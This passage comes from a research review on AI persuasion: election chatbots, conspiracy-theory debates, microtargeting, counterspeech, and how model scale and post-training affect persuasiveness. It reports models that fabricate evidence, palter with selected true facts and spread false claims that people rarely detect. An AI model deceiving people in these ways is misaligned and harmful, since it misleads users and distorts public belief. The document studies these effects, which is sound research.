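The June 2026 experiments, which compared AI with human persuaders, also suggest that inaccurate claims contribute to persuasion. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, but the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%. If inaccurate claims had no effect, excluding them should have improved the prediction. The researchers also found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion.

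The drop from 89% to 75% is not conclusive, because with only 13 groups, one or two unusually inaccurate models could produce much of it. Errors in the accuracy ratings could also contribute, since discarding true claims by mistake would make the count of accurate claims a worse predictor of persuasion, even if only true claims persuaded anyone.

### Elections in three countries

Political campaigns provide a comparison in which one side's chatbot is less accurate even though no one told it to be. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) had chatbots argue for one of two leading candidates in the United States, Canada and Poland. A search-based model from Perplexity rated the accuracy of the chatbots' statements from 0 to 100. The vote effects below are differences in the share of people who said they would vote for a candidate,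 between those whose chatbot supported that candidate and those whose chatbot supported the rival.

| Election | More accurate side | Less accurate side | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | Harris, +3.1 points | Trump, +2.2 points | 22.5 |
| Canada | Carney, +8.4 points | Poilievre, +9.8 points | 2.2 |
| Poland | Trzaskowski, +9.5 points | Nawrocki, +6.3 points | 6.3 |

(The Canadian and Polish figures are for the standard prompt.)

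In each country both chatbots won votes, including the less accurate one, and the intervals around the two effects overlap widely. But the candidates differed in much besides the accuracy of their chatbots, so these results can't show how much accuracy helped or hurt. The accuracy gap in the US was about 35 points in the chatbot's first message and narrowed by roughly 9 points with each further message, mostly because the pro-Trump chatbot became more accurate.

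To check whether the rating model was politically biased, Lin and colleagues showed 80 of its evaluations to 407 Democrats and 394 Republicans. On average, participants agreed with all 80, but they were reading the model's verdicts and may have been persuaded by them. The pattern also appeared when 12 other models wrote opening messages for the same election, with the pro-Trump messages scoring 49 points lower on average. In a commentary quoted by Nature Asia (2025), Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai suggest that AI persuasion can exploit imbalances in what models "know", even when the models are instructed to be truthful.

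The Canadian experiment also shows that persuasion and accuracy don't always trade off. Chatbots instructed to avoid facts and evidence had an average accuracy of 76, compared with 81 for the others. They were also less persuasive, at least for Poilievre, whose gain in votes after a conversation was 2.5 points, compared with 7.2 for the others.

### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

Conspiracy theories allow a more direct comparison, because the same model can argue for or against the same kind of belief and one side is usually false. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) examined whether good evidence could persuade people to abandon such theories. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested arguments both for and against them in four experiments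 with 3,996 Americans.

Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, such as the claim that the moon landing was a hoax, and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. Only people who answered between 25 and 75 took part, so their belief could rise or fall. A computer then assigned them to a chatbot that argued for the theory or one that argued against it. The researchers allowed the chatbots to invent evidence, except in the third experiment, where they told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. A fact-checking model rated 91% of the theories false and 2% true.

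| Model | Belief change when arguing for | Belief change when arguing against | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to be truthful | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |

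"False" here means a score below 40, a stricter test than in the UK experiments.

When GPT-4o could lie, it raised belief about as much as it lowered it. In the first experiment, the two effects differed by 1.5 points (95% interval −1.0 to 4.0). The newer models that lied more weren't more persuasive. Gemini's share of false claims was more than twice Claude's, but Gemini raised belief less.

These figures compare people's beliefs before and after the conversation, without a control group. If belief tended to rise by 2 points whatever the chatbot argued, the actual effects in the first row would be 11.6 and 14.1, and the true side would have the larger effect. Costello and colleagues left out a control group because earlier experiments had found almost no change after a chat about something else, so a rise that large is unlikely. Such a rise wouldn't change the total distance between the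 two groups, about 26 points.

Instructing GPT-4o to be truthful cut the effect of arguing for a conspiracy theory by more than half, and barely changed the effect of arguing against one. In about 15% of the conversations in which it was told to promote a theory, it didn't, and it often ended up arguing against the theory as it went through the facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. In the rest, belief rose by between 7 and 8 points, which is 64% of the standard model's effect. Of the 7 points by which the instruction reduced the overall effect, roughly 4 came from weaker arguments and 3 from conversations in which GPT-4o didn't argue as instructed.

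This seems to conflict with the UK finding that fabrication didn't help, probably because someone arguing about a real policy can find plenty of true facts on either side, while someone arguing that the moon landing was faked has to invent good evidence. The number of claims can't explain the loss by itself. GPT-4o made about as many checkable claims per conversation in the truthful experiment (12.0) as in the one before (12.6), although these averages include the conversations in which it argued against the theories. The content of the claims, or how firmly the model states them, must also matter.

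The truthful version was a separate experiment with younger participants, so the comparison isn't randomised. But arguing against the theories worked about equally well in both experiments, so differences between the samples are unlikely to explain the result.

Even the truthful GPT-4o raised belief in theories that were nearly all false. It could do this by paltering, which means using selected true facts to mislead. For example, a chatbot could truthfully say that NASA no longer has its original tapes of the first moonwalk, but leave out that good copies of the broadcast survive. In the standard GPT-4o experiment, the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims still raised belief by 11.5 points. A fact-checker who rates claims one at a time would find little wrong with these conversations.

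GPT-5.2 was the exception among the newer models. When asked to promote a conspiracy theory, it argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations and refused in another 15.6%. Belief in the theory fell by 14.0 points. This result reflects the model's willingness to promote such theories more than its skill at persuasion, but it shows that a developer can build a capable model that mostly won't argue for them, even with permission to lie.

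Arguments for the true side did better on some measures. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the chatbot argued against their theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. In the fourth experiment, people wrote a mock social media post and said whether they would share it. Conversations against the theories cut the share of people willing to post in support of them by 24 percentage points. When Claude and Grok argued for the theories, each raised that share by less than 9 points, and neither increase was statistically significant. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they come to believe.

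### Can people tell?

If false claims persuade as well as true ones, people presumably aren't noticing them. In the June 2026 experiments, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues asked the people being persuaded whether their partner had "lied or made things up". The correlation between their answers and the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate was only 0.05. People's sense of having learned a lot was also as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. An unrestricted AI made about 37 claims in a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes, which leaves little time to check them.

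The conspiracy experiments had a similar result. In the first, people rated the chatbot's arguments as stronger when it promoted the theory than when it debunked it (4.11 against 3.84 out of 5), and said they learned more new information from it. They rated it about equally unbiased in both cases. Everyone had chosen a theory they already found partly believable, so the debunking was less welcome.

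People may be better at spotting false arguments when they already know something about the subject. In the quiz experiment that compared Claude with paid human persuaders, some quiz takers seemed to catch Claude making false arguments and trust it less afterwards.

People also respond when someone points out the falsehoods. After each conversation promoting a conspiracy theory, Costello and colleagues told participants that the chatbot might have misled them and had a second chatbot rebut its false claims. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the conversation. That is encouraging, but the correction came immediately and addressed the exact claims people had just read, which would rarely happen outside a study.

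A general warning about the source is easier to give, but it can also weaken true messages. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had GPT-4.1 correct economic misconceptions held by 2,144 Americans. A short warning that the model was biased against the participant's party made the correction 28% less effective.

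## Fitting the message to the reader

The same text may persuade one reader and not another. A language model can write a separate version for every reader at almost no cost, so many people worry about microtargeting, which means tailoring messages to small groups or individuals.

Researchers use the word "personalisation" for three different things:

- using data about a person, such as age, party or personality, to guess which arguments will appeal to them
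- using the reasons the person has given for their opinion
- answering the particular post or situation at hand, such as an abusive comment in an online thread

Tailoring to personal data can only help if people respond differently to the same message, and *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025) notes that researchers dispute how often they do. Suppose a city wants support for a new tram line and has two arguments, one about cheaper travel and one about cleaner air. Half the residents are commuters and half are parents, and the arguments have these invented effects:

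| Reader | Cheaper travel | Cleaner air |
|---|---|---|
| Commuters | 8 points | 4 points |
| Parents | 4 points | 8 points |

Sending everyone the same argument moves opinion by 6 points on average. Matching arguments to readers raises this to 8, and mismatching them lowers it to 4. Matching therefore gains 2 points over an untargeted message and 4 over a mismatched one. If both groups found cheaper travel more convincing, the city should use that argument for everyone, and matching would add nothing.

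### Personal information in conversations

In the UK conversation experiments, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tried three ways of using personal information:

- **Prompting.** They added the person's initial rating of the issue, and the person's written explanation of it, to the model's instructions.
- **Training on personalised conversations.** They trained models on earlier persuasive conversations, about half of which came with the person's rating, explanation and nine further details. These were age, gender, education, ideology, party, political knowledge, trust in AI, confidence in the opinion and how important the issue seemed.
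- **Choosing between replies.** A reward model predicted which of at least 12 candidate replies would persuade best. In a random half of conversations, it had the same personal information to help it choose.

Across all three methods, personalisation added 0.43 points to the persuasive effect (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64). The gain was similar for each method and never more than 1 point. By comparison, telling a model to argue with facts and evidence added 2.29 points.

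All three methods used people's stated reasons, and two also used demographic and political details. The experiments therefore can't show whether the gain came from the reasons, the details, or both.

The experiments were large enough to make this small gain statistically clear. The interval around a difference narrows with the square root of the number of people. In the invented example in the first section, two groups of 1,000 people gave an interval of about 1.3 points either way after adjusting for first ratings. An experiment of that size would detect a true gain of 0.43 points only about one time in ten. With 40,000 conversations per group, the interval would shrink to about 0.2 points either way, which is close to what Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found with more than 91,000 persuasive conversations in total. We can be fairly confident that the personal information helped, but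 it added only about 5% to the 9.4-point effect of an average conversation.

### Static messages with and without targeting

Studies of static messages seem to give conflicting results on whether personalisation works. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, found no benefit. GPT-4 wrote some readers a 200-word political message using between one and nine facts about them, such as their age, occupation, religion and party. Other readers got a message written without personal data, a message tailored to the wrong attributes, or no message. All 8,587 US participants then answered five questions about their support for one of four policy positions.

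| Issue | Untargeted message | Correctly targeted | Wrongly targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 6.4 points | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Sanctions on China | 11.9 points | 7.3 | 4.2 |
| Support for NATO | 8.4 points | 5.6 | 1.0 |
| Renewable energy | 1.1 points | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| **Weighted average** | **6.2 points** | **4.8** | **3.1** |

On average, correct targeting was 1.4 points less persuasive than no targeting, a difference that could be due to chance. The published p-value implies an interval from about −3.6 to 0.8 points. That interval includes the small gain of 0.43 points in the conversation experiments, so the two results are compatible. Giving GPT-4 more facts about the reader made no clear difference either.

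On China and NATO, though, correctly targeted messages were significantly less persuasive than untargeted ones. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that GPT-4 may misjudge what a demographic group believes, or reduce its members to a stereotype. The best argument for a policy may also be the same for nearly everyone, in which case tailoring could replace it with a weaker one. Hackenburg and Margetts stress in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024) that they don't consider personalisation ineffective in general, since they tested only one model and one way of prompting it.

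Two other papers reported that tailoring made messages more persuasive. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, ran seven studies with 1,788 people. GPT-3 and ChatGPT wrote adverts and political appeals for people with particular personality traits or moral values. Results were in the expected direction in 30 of 33 tests and statistically significant in 20. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, used the same two kinds of model to rewrite British political adverts for people high or low in openness to experience, a trait that includes seeking out new experiences.

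These studies differ from the one by Hackenburg and Margetts in what they measured and what they compared the targeted messages with.

| Study | Comparison | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and Margetts | Untargeted message, wrongly targeted message or no message | Support for a policy |
| Matz and colleagues, first six studies | Messages for people with other traits or values | Ratings of the message; in three studies, also willingness to pay or donate |
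| Matz and colleagues, final study | Generic advert | Ratings of the advert; willingness to pay |
| Simchon and colleagues | Adverts aimed at people with more or less openness | Ratings of the advert |

The estimated effect of targeting can depend on what targeted messages are compared with. If Hackenburg and Margetts had compared them only with wrongly targeted messages, they would have estimated a benefit of 1.7 points instead of a loss of 1.4, although neither difference is statistically significant. As in the tram example, a matched message can be more persuasive than a mismatched one without being more persuasive than a good message written for everyone. Matz and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell from most of their studies whether matching helped or mismatching hurt.

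Their final study is more informative because it included generic adverts. ChatGPT wrote adverts for 297 people based on each person's most pronounced personality trait, which earlier surveys had measured. For people low in conscientiousness, one advert promoted a weekend in Rome as a chance to sleep in and forget about schedules. In a comparison of only the first Rome advert each person saw, people shown a personalised one rated it about 0.4 points higher on a seven-point scale than people shown a generic one. They were also willing to pay $117 more for the trip, though the interval for that difference only just excludes zero. For Nike trainers, neither difference was significant.

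The Rome result may not apply to political messages. A holiday advert can offer one person nightlife and another museums, in effect selling them different holidays. A campaign for a new tax has less room to adapt because it has to promote the same tax to everyone.

### A persuasive-looking message may not change minds

People who rate a message as persuasive may mean that it is well written, that they already agree with it or that it would convince someone else. Simchon and colleagues had about 800 people per model each rate the persuasiveness of ten adverts on a scale from 1 to 5. For ChatGPT's adverts, each standard deviation of mismatch between the reader's openness and the advert's lowered the rating by 0.03 points, less than 1% of the scale's range. For GPT-3's adverts, the effect was 0.01 points and not statistically significant.

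Simchon and colleagues argue that small effects add up across an electorate. In their simulation, replacing a typical mismatch with a perfect match would persuade 2,490 more people per 100,000. But the simulation counts someone as persuaded if their rating of the advert passes the midpoint of the scale. A voter could rate an advert 4 out of 5 without changing their opinion, so the 2,490 figure doesn't measure changed opinions or votes.

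A meta-analysis cited in defence of ratings found a correlation of 0.41 between perceived persuasiveness and attitudes or intentions, which means that ratings account for only about 17% of the variation in those outcomes. A difference of a few hundredths of a point in ratings is therefore very weak evidence of how far opinion would move.

In an experiment by Hackenburg and Margetts, people who read a correctly targeted message were 4.3 percentage points more likely than readers of an untargeted one to say their message would best persuade someone "somewhat similar" to themselves. Some of them apparently noticed the fit, yet the targeted messages were no more persuasive on average.

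Where tailoring does improve ratings, telling people about it may not remove the advantage. In one of the studies by Matz and colleagues, telling some participants that an AI had written the adverts for particular personalities made no significant difference to the effect of matching. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, reached a similar conclusion about pop-up warnings on political adverts.

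### Replies to a particular post

Counterspeech is a reply to a hateful or abusive post, meant to make the conversation more civil. In *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech*, Cima, Miaschi and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model writes better counterspeech when given information beyond the post itself. They had Llama 2 13B, a small model from 2023, reply to 128 toxic comments from five Reddit forums about US politics.

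Their "generic" replies responded to the specific comment. The adapted versions added earlier messages from the thread, ten past comments by the same author, extra training on other online conversations, or some combination of these. The researchers chose the generic version and six adapted ones for people to judge, with 20 replies from each. One group of 2,444 people saw only the toxic comment and the reply. Another 2,353 also saw the previous message and a summary of the comment author's interests and writing style. Both groups rated, from 1 to 5, how likely the reply was to persuade the comment's author to return to the conversation civilly, and how likely it was to make the whole conversation more civil.

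Four of the six adapted versions scored significantly worse than the generic one on both questions. All four had received extra training, and between 36% and 91% of each version's replies made no recognisable attempt to moderate the conversation, with many being ordinary Reddit remarks. The other two versions used the original model and did at least as well as the generic one. In the group that saw only the comment and reply, the version given both the thread and the author's past comments scored significantly higher than the generic one on persuading the author. In the group that saw the context, the version given only the thread scored significantly higher on that question.

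This is weak evidence that context makes replies more persuasive. The raters were guessing how a stranger would react, and none of the people being replied to saw the replies. The raters also hardly agreed with each other, scoring 0.002 and 0.003 on the two persuasion questions, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Thousands of ratings can still reveal a small average difference, but a single rating gives almost no information about the reply. Length could also explain the result, because replies written with the thread and past comments averaged 74 tokens, compared with 56 for the generic ones.

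Cima, Avvenuti and colleagues (2025), in *Contextualized Counterspeech*, had already reported the same experiment, so the two papers don't provide independent support.

In contrast, a field experiment by Bär, Maarouf and Feuerriegel (2024) found, according to Cima and colleagues, that replies tailored to a hateful post could make its author's later posts more toxic, while a generic warning reduced hateful posting. The experiment measured what people did, which makes it more relevant than ratings by bystanders. But its tailored replies were ones that responded to the content of the post, which even the generic replies in the 2026 study did. It also compared tailored replies with warnings, so the warning may have mattered more than the lack of tailoring.

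### Does conversation already adapt to the reader?

One hypothesis is that personal data adds little in a conversation because the model can adapt without it. Someone who objects that a policy will raise their rent has told the model what they care about, and the next reply can address it. Jones and Bergen give reasons to expect this: language models are very sensitive to context, can pick up cues from how someone writes, and can ask questions to learn more. If so, the model might learn little from a person's age or party that it wouldn't soon find out anyway.

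None of these studies tested that hypothesis. The small gain of 0.43 points is consistent with it, and so is the finding that conversations persuade more than static messages, but both have other possible explanations. The gain may be small because people respond to arguments in similar ways, and conversations may persuade more because they are longer than static messages.

Some evidence counts against the hypothesis that conversation makes personal data redundant. If it did, the data should be more useful in static messages, where the model can't learn anything from the reader, but Hackenburg and Margetts found no benefit there. However, their experiment used demographic and political attributes, and people's own reasons might have helped more. The weak results of the deep canvassing prompt, which told models to draw out people's views before arguing, also give the hypothesis little support.

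A direct test would randomly assign people to a static message or a conversation, and randomly vary whether the model sees their stated reasons beforehand. If the model already adapts to people during a conversation, seeing their reasons should increase persuasion more for static messages than for conversations. The experiment would need to be very large, because the gain in conversation is under half a point and the test would have to distinguish it from the gain for static messages.

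## Model size and training compute

Larger models tend to be more persuasive. In the main experiments, a tenfold increase in scale was associated with roughly 1.5 to 3 more points of opinion change, whereas giving a model personal data about the reader added less than half a point. It is less clear whether these gains continue at the scale of today's leading models, because their developers rarely disclose model sizes.

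### The equation for static messages

In the 24-model experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues planned in advance to relate each model's persuasive effect to the natural logarithm of its number of parameters. They fitted this equation:

effect = 5.77 + 1.26 × (ln N − average of ln N)

Here N is the number of parameters. Subtracting the average, which statisticians call centring, makes 5.77 the effect in points for a model of average size. The 1.26 is the gain for each increase of 1 in the logarithm (95% interval 0.65 to 1.87). The predicted gap between two models depends only on the ratio of their sizes:

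gap = 1.26 × ln(larger size ÷ smaller size)

Doubling a model's size therefore adds 1.26 × 0.693, or about 0.87 points. A tenfold increase adds 1.26 × 2.303, or about 2.9 points (95% interval 1.5 to 4.3).

| Change in size | Parameters added | Predicted gain | Gain per billion parameters added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion to 10 billion | 9 billion | 2.9 points | 0.32 points |
| 10 billion to 100 billion | 90 billion | 2.9 points | 0.032 points |
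| 100 billion to 1 trillion | 900 billion | 2.9 points | 0.0032 points |

Each tenfold increase in parameters adds the same 2.9 points, so the gain per added parameter shrinks as models grow. Each further 2.9 points also requires a model that takes ten times as much compute to train, even if the amount of training text stays the same.

Hackenburg and colleagues give the average model size as 37.9 billion parameters. That appears to be the ordinary mean, and the two commercial models contribute 25 billion of it. Averaging the logarithms instead gives roughly 6 billion. The choice of average changes the predicted effect of each model but not the gap between any two. With the equation centred on 6 billion, the predicted effect is about 10.7 points for a model with 300 billion parameters and almost nothing for the smallest model, Pythia-70M. Six billion is the more plausible centre, because using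 37.9 billion would change those predictions to 8.4 and −2.2 points, and the negative value would mean that Pythia's incoherent messages pushed people away from the position they argued for.

The link between size and persuasion held when the researchers compared models within families and when they left out Pythia-70M. Adding nonlinear terms to the equation did not significantly improve its fit. The number of parameters was a much stronger predictor of persuasiveness than the amount of training text.

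### Are the largest models "barely more persuasive"?

The equation predicts that a model with 300 billion parameters will be about 4.7 points more persuasive than one with 7 billion (1.26 × ln(300 ÷ 7); 95% interval 2.4 to 7.0). That is about four-fifths of the 5.77-point average effect. Yet Hackenburg and colleagues describe the leading models of the time as "barely more persuasive" than models at least ten times smaller.

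Their phrase fits the direct comparisons between models better than it fits the equation. Neither Claude 3 Opus nor GPT-4 Turbo was significantly more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B, and Llama-2-13B performed about as well as the first two. But these small models may not be typical of their size. The equation describes the average trend, and individual models typically differed from it by about 1 point.

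The direct comparisons are also imprecise. Only about 350 people read Qwen1.5-7B's messages, so the 95% interval for the difference between that model and a commercial one is probably about ±2.8 points. A commercial model could have been 2 points more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B without the experiment detecting it. The results show that some small models came close to the largest ones, but "barely" understates the average difference.

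The sizes of the two commercial models are also guesses. Hackenburg and colleagues assumed 300 billion parameters for each, which they considered a conservative minimum, and mentioned unconfirmed reports of about 1.7 trillion. A 4.7-point gap between a 7-billion-parameter model and a 300-billion-parameter one implies a gain of 2.9 points per tenfold increase in size. If the larger model had 1.7 trillion parameters, the gain would be 2.0 points. They got similar results when they assumed sizes of a trillion parameters or more, but returns to size then diminished even faster.

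The largest open model had 72 billion parameters, so the only evidence above that size comes from the two commercial models. These were also the only models post-trained by their makers. If that training made them less persuasive, it would have hidden some of the benefit of size. Hackenburg and colleagues think this is unlikely, because such training would probably also damage useful skills such as creative writing and argument.

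### Variation across issues

The estimate of 1.26 is an average over ten issues, and the benefit of size varied across them with a standard deviation of 0.87. If the benefits follow a bell curve, a tenfold increase in size would add between 0.9 and 4.9 points on about two-thirds of issues and might add nothing on some of the others.

In the preprint, Hackenburg and colleagues report that messages about affirmative action had a fairly small effect, with sharply diminishing returns to model size, while messages about veterans' healthcare had a much larger effect and returns that diminished less. They point out that the gains from size may differ less between such issues when measured relative to the messages' existing effect. For example, if doubling a model's size adds 1 point where messages already move people by 10 points, and 0.5 points where they move people by 5, the gain is 10% in both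 cases.

It is unclear whether larger models gain most on issues where people are easiest to persuade. The estimated correlation between an issue's average effect and its benefit from model size was 0.35, but with only ten issues, the interval was too wide to settle this (−0.43 to 0.86).

### Adjusting for task completion

Larger models in the experiment also had higher task completion scores. To see whether this explained their advantage, Hackenburg and colleagues added the score to their analysis. The association between size and persuasion then shrank towards zero and was no longer statistically significant, but the score still predicted persuasion.

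Suppose, for example, that a message that completes the task moves opinion by 8 points, whichever model wrote it, and a message that fails has no effect. If a small model completes the task 60% of the time, its average effect is 4.8 points. If a large model always completes it, its average effect is 8 points. The 3.2-point difference comes entirely from how often each model completes the task.

The real data are consistent with this explanation, but the researchers say it should be "held lightly". They didn't randomly assign size or task completion, and they didn't design the experiment to separate their effects. If larger models also choose better arguments, adjusting for the score will also remove some of the benefit of those arguments.

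The experiment also had only 24 models, and larger models tended to complete the task more often, so the analysis could easily miss a modest effect of size. The non-significant result after adjusting for task completion doesn't rule out that a 300-billion-parameter model is more persuasive than a 7-billion-parameter one when both complete the task.

### Training compute in conversations

In the UK conversation experiments, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues measured scale by training compute instead of parameters. They used the base-10 logarithm of compute, so the slope is the gain in points for a tenfold increase in compute. A more flexible curve did not predict the results significantly better than a straight line.

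| Models | Gain per tenfold increase in compute | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 1.59 points | 1.07 to 2.13 |
| Open models with identical post-training | 1.83 points | 1.42 to 2.25 |
| Models with their developers' own post-training | 0.32 points | −1.18 to 1.85 |

The researchers had planned the analysis of all models in advance, but not the separate analyses of the two groups.

The open models provide the best evidence on scale, because the researchers post-trained them all on the same 100,000 examples of ordinary conversation. The slope predicts a 6.8-point gain in persuasion from Qwen1.5-0.5B to Llama3-405B, which used about 5,000 times as much training compute. This is still a correlation, since Llama and Qwen models also differ in their pretraining text and design, but differences in post-training can't explain it.

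The 1.83 points can't be compared directly with the 2.9 points for static messages, because compute depends on the amount of training text as well as the number of parameters. If a developer increases only the parameters tenfold, compute rises tenfold and the conversation slope predicts 1.8 points. If the developer also increases the text tenfold, compute rises a hundredfold and the slope predicts 3.7 points.

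In their preprint, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues suggest that scale may improve conversations more than static messages. This is plausible because a conversation gives a model more chances to use its knowledge and answer objections, but the direct evidence is limited. The advantage of conversation over a static message was slightly larger for GPT-4.5 than for the smaller GPT-4o, but the two comparisons come from separate experiments and the models had different post-training.

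### Why developers' own models don't show the same trend

Among models post-trained by their developers, those trained with more compute were not reliably more persuasive. The third UK experiment included four of these models.

| Model | Estimated training compute (10²⁴ operations) | Persuasive effect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 38 | 8.62 points |
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 38 | 11.76 points |
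| GPT-4.5 | 210 | 10.51 points |
| Grok-3 | 464 | 9.05 points |

Both larger models were more persuasive than the August version of GPT-4o but less persuasive than the March version. The apparent effect of scale therefore depends on which version they are compared with, even though both versions have the same estimated compute. The two versions differ in their post-training.

Confounding of this kind could hide a real benefit of scale. At 1.83 points per tenfold increase, GPT-4.5 should be about 1.4 points more persuasive than GPT-4o, and Grok-3 about 2.0 points more. Post-training that gives the smaller model an advantage of 3 points would more than cancel either gain. Confounding can also exaggerate the benefit of scale if a company spends more on post-training its largest models.

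Errors in the compute estimates may also flatten the trend, because random errors make a real relationship look weaker than it is. Most of the estimates for commercial models come from the research group Epoch AI. For GPT-4.5, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues multiplied Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 by ten, because industry insiders had suggested that GPT-4.5 used about ten times as much compute.

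It is also possible that the benefits of scale really shrink for the largest models. The open models with identical post-training were trained with at most about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, close to the estimate for GPT-4o. Above that, the only evidence comes from GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, whose post-training the researchers could neither control nor observe. The experiments therefore can't show whether the trend flattens there or whether differences in post-training obscure it.

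The two slopes aren't clearly incompatible either. The interval for developers' models just includes 1.83. In a direct test, their slope was 1.39 points lower than the open models' slope, but the interval for this difference (0.11 to 2.72) narrowly excludes zero.

Predictions about future models are uncertain because they depend on which models are used to estimate the slope. Using the slope for all models, the researchers predict that ten times the compute of current leading models would add 1.59 points to a starting effect of 10.6 points, and a hundred times would add 3.19. The corresponding gains would be 0.3 and 0.6 points using the slope for developers' models, and 1.8 and 3.7 points using the slope for identically trained open models.

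Having language models persuade one another would be an inexpensive way to test more sizes, but the results may not apply to people. *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models* (2026) reports that larger models were more persuasive overall than smaller models from the same families, mostly because they had more influence when every model in a group was the same. In mixed groups, the general advantage of size disappeared. Whether a benchmark finds a benefit from size could therefore depend on which model it uses as the persuadee.

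### The forecast of a ceiling

In their 2024 preprint, Hackenburg and colleagues predicted an "imminent ceiling" on how much larger models could improve the persuasiveness of static messages. In the published paper, they wrote more cautiously that such a ceiling may come soon. Their original equation, with its coefficient of 1.26, adds 2.9 points for every tenfold increase in model size without limit, so it doesn't predict a ceiling. They based the forecast on two other arguments. First, if larger models are more persuasive because they complete the task better, they have little left to gain, because the leading models already had full marks for task completion. Second, a curve that levels off fitted the data slightly better than the original equation.

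That curve is log-logistic, so persuasion rises with model size toward a maximum, which Hackenburg and colleagues put at about 12 points. It predicts that a model with 3 trillion parameters would be less than 1 point more persuasive than one with 300 billion, and that a model with 30 trillion would be only 1.25 points more persuasive. The original equation gives gains of 2.9 and 5.8 points for the same two models. A power law, which the researchers also tried, gives gains of perhaps as much as 5 points.

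The data don't distinguish sharply between these curves. When the researchers removed one model at a time and predicted its result from the others, the average error was 1.40 for the log-logistic curve, 1.47 for the logarithmic one and 1.51 for the power law. The case for levelling off is stronger if the commercial models are assumed to have 1.7 trillion parameters, but that size is also unconfirmed. A summary by Bocconi University, where one of the researchers works, presents the paper's assumption as fact when it refers to "today's 300-billion-parameter giants".

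The forecast applied only to single political messages, written without information about the reader by models that hadn't been trained to persuade. The researchers warned that such training could raise the limit on persuasiveness. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand et al., 2026) tested it on an 8-billion-parameter model in an experiment that divided 835 Americans into five groups. Training on persuasive arguments increased attitude change by 0.30 standard deviations compared with the same model before that training. This result doesn't contradict the forecast, because the model's size stayed the same, but it shows that training could make models more persuasive even if making them larger no longer did.

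In the same experiment, texts by GPT-4 changed attitudes no more than neutral texts did. This is only weak evidence that larger models aren't more persuasive, because each group had about 170 people and the experiment could have missed an effect of up to about 0.2 standard deviations.

Later results for static messages are compatible with a ceiling but don't confirm it. In the UK experiments, GPT-4.5's messages were only 0.8 points more persuasive than GPT-4o's, although GPT-4.5 was trained with an estimated five and a half times as much compute. Both models' effects were well below 12 points, but the issues and participants differed from those in the 24-model experiment. A slope of 1.59 points per tenfold increase in compute would also predict a gain of 1.2 points, which is too close to 0.8 to show whether the benefits of scale are levelling off.

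Conversations have since exceeded the estimated 12-point maximum for static messages. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, unrestricted AI persuaders moved opinion by an average of 13.9 points. This shows that 12 points isn't a general limit on AI persuasion, but it doesn't refute the forecast for static messages, because these models held long conversations and were instructed to supply facts. With short, slow replies, they moved opinion by less than 12 points.

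Chen and colleagues attribute the greater persuasiveness of recent models to their greater general capability. In their first experiment, conversations about college tuition for immigrants without legal status increased the share of people on the model's side by 20.3 percentage points. A campaign video increased it by 13.5 points. An earlier study with an older model found no significant difference in persuasiveness between AI and campaign adverts. But the video lasted a minute at most, while the chatbots typically wrote more than 600 words over seven turns. The developers have not disclosed the sizes of the newer models, so it is impossible to tell from these results how much of any improvement since 2024 came from scale and how much from post-training.

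## Fine-tuning and other post-training

Two releases of the same model can differ in persuasiveness by more than the gain expected from a large increase in scale. In their third UK experiment, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues compared OpenAI's August 2024 and March 2025 releases of GPT-4o, which have the same estimated training compute. The newer release moved opinion by 3.50 points more (95% interval 2.91 to 4.09). The researchers' trend across all models implies that using a hundred times the compute of the leading models would add only 3.19 points. They conclude that new post-training techniques are more likely than larger models to make AI more persuasive.

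The 3.50-point gap between the two releases is based partly on conversations in which the researchers had boosted both releases with a method described below. The gap between the releases as OpenAI supplied them was 3.15 points (2.32 to 3.99). That is about the same as the prediction for a hundredfold increase, which has an interval of roughly 2.1 to 4.3, and clearly larger than the 1.59 points predicted for a tenfold increase.

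The researchers also couldn't see what OpenAI had changed, so they inferred that post-training made the difference. Their first experiment offers a cleaner comparison, because Alibaba publishes both the base model Qwen1.5-72B and its own chat version. The researchers tested the chat version and also gave the base model the same post-training as their other open models. Alibaba's version moved opinion by 8.7 points and the researchers' version by 6.3. With about 1,100 people per version, the true gap could be anywhere from about 1 to 4 points. Based on the trend across identically trained open models, a gain of 2.4 points would otherwise take about 20 times the compute.

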